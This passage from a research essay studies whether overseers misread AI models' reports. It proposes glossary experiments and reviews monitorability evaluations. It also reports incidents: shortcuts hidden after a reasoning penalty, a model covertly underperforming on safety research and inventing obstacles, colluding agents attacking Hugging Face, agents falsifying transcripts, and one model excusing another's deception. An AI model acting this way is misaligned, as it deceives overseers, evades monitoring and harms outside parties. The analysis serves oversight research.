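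Suppose each group makes 200 decisions about faulty work. These numbers are invented. Reviewers without the glossary approve 80 of the 200 (40%), and reviewers with it approve 40 (20%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 11 to 29 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

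This calculation treats every decision as independent, but if each group consists of 20 reviewers who make ten decisions each, some reviewers will be lenient throughout. With a correlation of 0.2 between one reviewer's decisions, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval widens to about 5 to 35 points. Recruiting more reviewers is therefore better than giving each one more reports.

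Such an experiment could also help explain a single failure. If the glossary never leads anyone to approve faulty work that they would otherwise have stopped, then a correct reading would have prevented 20 of every 40 bad approvals made without the glossary. So if an engineer in similar circumstances approved a faulty fix, there is a 50% chance that they would have stopped it with a correct reading. That chance is substantial, but not high enough to say that the misreading probably caused the approval.

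The glossary might work just by making people suspicious. To check this, the researchers could give a third group a note of the same length that urges them to read carefully but doesn't explain "verified". If the note reduces bad approvals as much as the glossary does, the word's meaning wasn't the problem. The researchers should also count how often each group rejects good work, because a group can reduce its bad approvals by rejecting more of everything. All the reports should be about the same length, since longer explanations make readers more confident without making them more accurate.

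### Separating misunderstanding from its rivals

Other groups of reviewers would read reports that mislead for a different reason. Half of each group would again receive an accurate glossary for the agent that wrote the reports.

| Problem with the report | Accurate glossary entry | Expected effect on bad approvals | A better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses "verified" in the planted sense | A check exists but may not have run | Clear fall | None needed if the glossary works |
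| The agent knows no check ran and lies | The check ran and the work passed | No fall, perhaps a rise | A log that the agent can't alter |
| The report never mentions checks | The check ran and the work passed | No change | A required answer about whether the check ran |
| The text is garbled | A translation of the garbled terms | Some fall, from a low starting point | Rewriting the report in plain words |

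Garbled text should make reviewers cautious even without a glossary. Asking them whether they understood each report would help confirm this. Reviewers whose reports use "verified" in the planted sense should usually say they understood.

The glossary has to be accurate because a false one could also reduce bad approvals. Reviewers who believe that "verified" might mean only that a check exists will be warier of a dishonest report too. Fewer bad approvals would therefore show only that how reviewers read the word affects what they approve. Tests of how the model classifies work are needed to show which reading is correct.

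An experiment with a planted difference can prove that a misunderstanding can cause bad approvals, but not that this happens with models in ordinary use. To prove that, researchers would have to find a difference that arose on its own, as OpenAI did with o3's "watchers", then write a glossary for it and test reviewers on real transcripts.

### What existing tests leave mixed together

Researchers could study misunderstandings by training a model to use a word in an unusual sense that they choose. Some already train models to hold known facts. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, train models to keep secrets, so tests on these models measure progress against concealment. A model with an odd sense of "verified" would answer questions freely, but the overseer would misunderstand the answers.

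OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of monitorability, which are of three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- **Process.** Experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
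- **Outcome.** Researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. The intervention tests come closest to showing that a misunderstanding caused a failure, because the researchers know what they changed. But they change the task, not the meaning of a word. If the monitor fails, the model may have left out the reason, disguised it, or stated it in words that the monitor misread, and the score is the same in each case.

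OpenAI also had models answer follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved more when they saw the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its answer. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in their answers. That is probably right in many cases, but a model that doesn't consider its action "sketchy" could also sincerely answer "no". Asking about the particular action would help show whether the model is withholding information or understands the word differently. Running the same monitor on the same transcripts with and without a glossary would also help.

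*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* has a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Converted to percentages, five models scored 97% to 99.9% for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage. These scores are good evidence that the models' reasoning was readable and mostly complete on difficult problems, but they don't measure whether a reader understood it correctly. The legibility rubric explicitly allows a high score for reasoning that is confused or doesn't help the reader predict the answer.

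The researchers tested their rater by damaging good reasoning: they encoded it, replaced words with nonsense or deleted steps, and the scores fell as they should. These changes all visibly damage the text, but a change in what "verified" means would not. The scores also cover only problems that the model solved correctly. This sensibly keeps poor ability from affecting the scores, but it excludes the cases that matter most here, in which a report is false but looks fine.

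Both sets of results describe models from 2025. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Korbak, now a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability". It also reports that Apollo Research found its tests of GPT-6 Astra less useful because the model often recognised that it was being evaluated. The same problem would affect a glossary experiment, because a model that suspects it is being tested may choose its words more carefully. Researchers could avoid this by using reports the model wrote during ordinary work.

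### Unmentioned shortcuts and covertly poor work

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The simplest explanation is that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts because the penalty fell on text about them. It could also have changed its vocabulary, because the same penalty would favour calling a shortcut something harmless, such as "tidying up", if whatever applied the penalty didn't recognise the phrase. Google could test this by finding phrases that became more common before unmentioned shortcuts and giving the monitor a glossary of them. If the share of shortcuts counted as unmentioned then fell back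 towards 11%, the model had been mentioning them in other words, whereas a share still near 36% would mean it had left them out.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes another failure that misunderstanding explains poorly. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as research on making models more capable. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. If Astra just had a lower standard for "finished" code than its overseers, it should have fallen short equally often in both sets of tasks. Staff had also seen it invent obstacles and abandon solutions that worked.

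Astra might have had a different concept of acceptable research, since the gap was associated with its ethical doubts. But a disagreement about what is acceptable doesn't explain why Astra kept quiet. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so concealment is the best current explanation but isn't proven.

A third possibility is that the model uses a private code. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, although Astra could evade monitors in tests that mostly instructed it to do so. This is evidence against deliberate codes, but weaker evidence about whether words changed meaning during training, because a model whose words have changed meaning isn't hiding anything and may use them openly.

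### What 1,300 transcripts revealed about motive

In another incident in July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

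Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

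The agents' behaviour, as well as their reasoning, supports this. Many knew that their tasks could not be solved through the specified flaw. They had also worked out how to calculate the flags, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents were wrong about a fact, and we need not suppose that they understood "flag" or "scorer" differently from people.

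They also didn't seem to misunderstand their limits. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat. Like the evidence about Mythos 5, this suggests they had the relevant concept but didn't act on it.

The 1,300 transcripts are not 1,300 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all of the agents were copies of the same two models and they read one another's messages. If investigators misread a word that all the agents use, they will make the same mistake in every transcript. Investigators could test their reading by editing a transcript and running the model again, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. But OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from research use, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it or ask it questions.

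They did misread one name, "PHASEONE". They first took it to be a phase of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent, named after the program it had to attack, PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. The name usually referred to an agent that directed much of the work and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments. This mistake meets two parts of the standard, since we know what the name stood for and what they took it to mean. But there is no report that any decision depended on the mistake, and they corrected it using a fuller set of transcripts.

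Other terms were odd enough to make readers wary. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would now disqualify them. One agent urged another to take a risk, writing "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". A reader who knows the term can see that the first agent is asking the second to sacrifice its own task because the second supposedly has nothing left to lose. Researchers could run a glossary experiment on real messages like this one, measuring how often monitors would stop the agents with and without definitions.

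The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private project under a harmless description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol reviewed the case and partly excused the agent because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

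This could be a concept mismatch over "approval", which people wouldn't normally think fellow attackers could give. It could equally be poor judgement or leniency towards another AI. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either copy meant to mislead them. Asking Sol to classify a range of approvals, including some that involve no AI agents, would help distinguish these explanations.

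None of this shows whether human misunderstanding allowed the attack to happen. OpenAI had noticed agents misusing the same system a few days earlier. It paused some tests, erased the agents' messages on 6 July and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. To show that staff approved the restart because they misunderstood something the agents wrote, we would need evidence of what those staff read and concluded. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident.

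### What incident reports should record

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need. They should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These would help to explain why a model acted as it did. To find out whether someone misunderstood it, an incident report should also record:

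- the exact text that the overseer saw, and when they saw it
- what the overseer took the important words to mean, preferably in a note from before the failure
- how the model used those words in other cases, including cases from before the incident
- what the overseer decided, and which other checks were in place
- what actually happened, from logs that the model couldn't alter

The last item is hard to guarantee because agents can falsify their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had made some commands appear different from the ones that actually ran. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but an investigator who checked an agent's report only against its transcript could be comparing two false accounts.

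The investigators of Flight 148 had to reconstruct the autopilot mode because nobody had arranged to record it. With AI systems, companies can store everything a model writes, so investigators are more likely to lack a record of what the overseer thought it meant.

### Results that would count against the worry

The most direct evidence against the worry would be a series of experiments on real models in which accurate glossaries made no difference. The experiments would have to be large. If both groups approved 20% of the faulty work, 200 decisions per group would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so an experiment could miss a moderate effect. Ruling out a difference of more than 2 points would take about 3,100 decisions per group. AI monitors could easily make that many, but the experiments would also have to test people, because a monitor may already share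 the model's odd sense of a word.

It would also be reassuring if reviewers without a glossary regularly noticed unusual uses of words and asked about them, or if careful searches of many models' reports found few words with unusual meanings. Misunderstanding would look like a minor cause if investigators had complete records of many incidents, including what the overseers understood at the time, and kept finding deception, silence or plain error. Incidents without those records can't count against misunderstanding in the same way, because a misreading could have happened without being recorded.
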